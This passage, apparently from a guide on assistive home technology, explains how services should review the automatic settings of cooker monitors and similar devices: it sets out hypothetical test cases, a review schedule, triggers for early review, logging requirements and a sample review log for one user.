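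A setting can go unchanged for more than one reason. Suppose the father's monitor has been on "ask" for three months. He believes that it will switch off the hob if he doesn't reply, so the installer explains that it won't. He then wants a countdown but can't read the menu. After the installer enlarges the text, the app sends a request for approval to his daughter, who thinks the therapist should decide. If the service had stopped after the first explanation, he would have known that the hob could stay on but still been unable to change the setting.

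A service with many homes can use the same tests to check its own work. In a hypothetical case, 40 monitors have stayed at their first level for three months, and their logs all look the same. Fourteen users cannot say what their monitor will do. Of the other 26, eight cannot change the level, and five of the remaining 18 have nobody who can approve a change. The last 13 each try a neighbouring level, and nine go back. The service would then have good evidence that the original level suited nine of the 40 users.

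The service could test how strongly the first level influences the final one by choosing the starting level at random for users who find two levels acceptable and for whom both are safe. It could then compare the groups after three months. Suppose 88% of those who started on "ask" still use it, while only 15% of those who started on a countdown have moved to "ask". The starting level then accounts for a gap of 73 percentage points. If people's preferences had determined the result, the two groups would have been much closer.

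### A review procedure

Reviews need fixed dates because a user who does not know about a setting will not ask for a review. The following schedule suits a new cooker monitor or feeding robot. The intervals are a judgement based on the cases above, not on a trial. A device that could injure someone quickly needs earlier checks.

| When | What the reviewer does |
|---|---|
| Installation | Records every level, who chose it and why, and demonstrates what the device does if nobody answers |
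| One week | Telephones to ask what the device has done and whether anything was a surprise |
| Four weeks | Visits, reads the log with the user, and runs the tests for knowledge, reach and authority |
| Three months | Repeats the tests, offers a trial of a neighbouring level, and compares the log with what is happening in the home |
| Every six months after that | Repeats the three-month visit |

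The visit matters because it might reveal facts that never enter a log, such as a jam-jar lid, a dog on the couch or a camping stove. In Lariviere and colleagues' study, the fall detector's failure was discovered at about 12 weeks and the mistake about the dog only in the fifth month, so a single check soon after installation could easily have missed both.

Some events should bring the next review forward:

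- a fall, a fire, an injury or a near miss, even if the device worked correctly
- a hospital stay, a new diagnosis or a change of medication
- a caregiver moving in, moving out or visiting less often
- a new cooker, wheelchair or bed, or a software update that changes what the device does
- a workaround, such as tape over a button or a sensor without its cable
- a request for a change that has waited more than a week
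- six cancellations among the last ten automatic actions.

The last threshold, six or more cancellations in ten shut-offs, allows for ordinary mistakes. If one shut-off in five is unwanted even at a well-chosen level, the cook would reach the threshold in less than 1% of groups of ten. If he objects to three in five, he would reach it in about 63% of them. The threshold will therefore miss some bad settings at first, and the fixed dates provide a second chance to find them.

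A service that supervises many homes cannot study every log closely. *Alert Reduction and Telemonitoring Process Optimization for Improving Efficiency*, which covers remote patient monitoring, recommends periodically identifying the users who set off the most alerts, perhaps the top ten. Their clinicians and the monitoring staff then discuss the causes and consider temporary thresholds for each user. An assistive service should also identify the homes with the fewest alerts. A cooker monitor may be silent because the cook is careful, or because he has unplugged it or stopped cooking.

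For each change, the log should record the date, the step, the old and new levels, who asked for it, who approved it, the reason and when the user found out. Between changes, it should count how often the device asked, how many questions went unanswered, how often it acted and how often someone cancelled the action. Without those counts, nobody can tell a level that has worked well fifty times from one that has never been used.

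| Date | What the reviewer found | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March, installation | He saw each level in action and chose "ask", with silence counting as a no | Telephone on 9 March |
| 9 March, call | The monitor had asked twice, and he had answered both times | No change |
| 30 March, visit | Three of nine questions had gone unanswered, and he thought the hob had switched itself off | After a demonstration, he chose a one-minute countdown |
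| 18 May, early review | He had cancelled six of the last ten countdowns, mostly while waiting for a large pot to boil | He agreed that the monitor should turn the heat down before starting a countdown |
| 1 June, visit | He had cancelled one of the last eight, and could change the level and change it back unaided | He tried "ask" for a week and returned to the countdown. Next visit on 1 December |

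The reviewer should record a decision to keep a setting as carefully as a decision to change it. "No change" on 9 March means only that a telephone call revealed no problem. The entry for 1 June shows that the father knew the alternatives, could reach them, had the authority to choose and preferred the level he had. If another therapist takes over in the autumn, she can see which settings have not been tested this way and start with those.
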